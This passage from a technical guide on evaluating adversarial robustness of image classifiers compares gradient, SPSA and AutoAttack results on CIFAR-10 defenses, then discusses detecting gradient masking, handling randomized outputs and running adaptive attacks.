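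*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives cases where comparing a gradient attack with a gradient-free one would have misled. The gradient-free attack was SPSA, with 256 random samples and 15 steps. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Network | Many-step gradient attack | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step adversarial training | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
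| Gradient clipping | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |

On the network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of the weight updates, SPSA did much worse than the gradient attack. Testers hope to see this pattern, but AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture. On the two published defenses in the last rows, SPSA and the gradient attack agreed almost exactly, and both overstated accuracy by about 30 points. SPSA uses more information from the network than a label-only attack, so a label-only attack with a similarly small budget would probably not have revealed more.

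### Making a failed attack more informative

A tester can make a failed attack more convincing as evidence of robustness by plotting accuracy against the number of queries, both for the defended model and for an undefended one of the same design. If the undefended model's accuracy falls to zero while the defended model's levels off well above it, the attack is unlikely to have failed because it had too few queries. A flat curve can still mean that the attack is stuck, as the Boundary Attack was on the MNIST network with rounded input. Rerunning the attack with longer steps or from a different starting image helps detect this.

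To check for randomness, the tester can submit one picture 100 times before starting the attack. If the labels vary, the tester can submit each picture several times during the search and take the majority label. If 5 percent of answers are wrong at random, using three queries per halving cuts the chance of an error in 18 halvings from 60 percent to about 12 percent, and using five cuts it to about 2 percent. Along with the final score, the tester should report how many times they submitted each finished picture and how many wrong answers were needed to count as a success.

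Adaptive attacks remain the best way to find out why another attack failed. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding complications only when simpler versions fail, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose. In their experience, no single method would have broken all thirteen defenses. For instance, leaving out the front end works against Boytsov and colleagues' design because that front end hardly changes the picture, but it might not work against a defense whose front end changes the picture more. A failed adaptive attack is also evidence only about that attack.

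Gomes proposed measuring masking directly, which would take less computation than a strong attack. One of his two best measures is the cosine between the perturbation from a single gradient step and the one from a ten-step attack, which should be high if the gradient at the original picture is a good guide. The other is how much the perturbation's direction changes from one attack step to the next. The cosine was 0.72 for networks with many-step adversarial training at 8/255, 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.12 for the network with gradient clipping.

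However, an ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, and its gradients were useful enough for the many-step attack to fool it every time. A low value can therefore come from a sharply curved loss surface rather than masked gradients. Gomes acknowledged that the values depend on the network's architecture, so a tester needs a robust network of the same design for comparison. He also acknowledged that the measures rest on intuition and experiments, not theory. His manuscript still contains drafting notes. The first measure also depends on the ten-step attack finding a good direction. If masking steers both attacks in the same wrong direction, their perturbations can agree closely and the measure will miss the masking.
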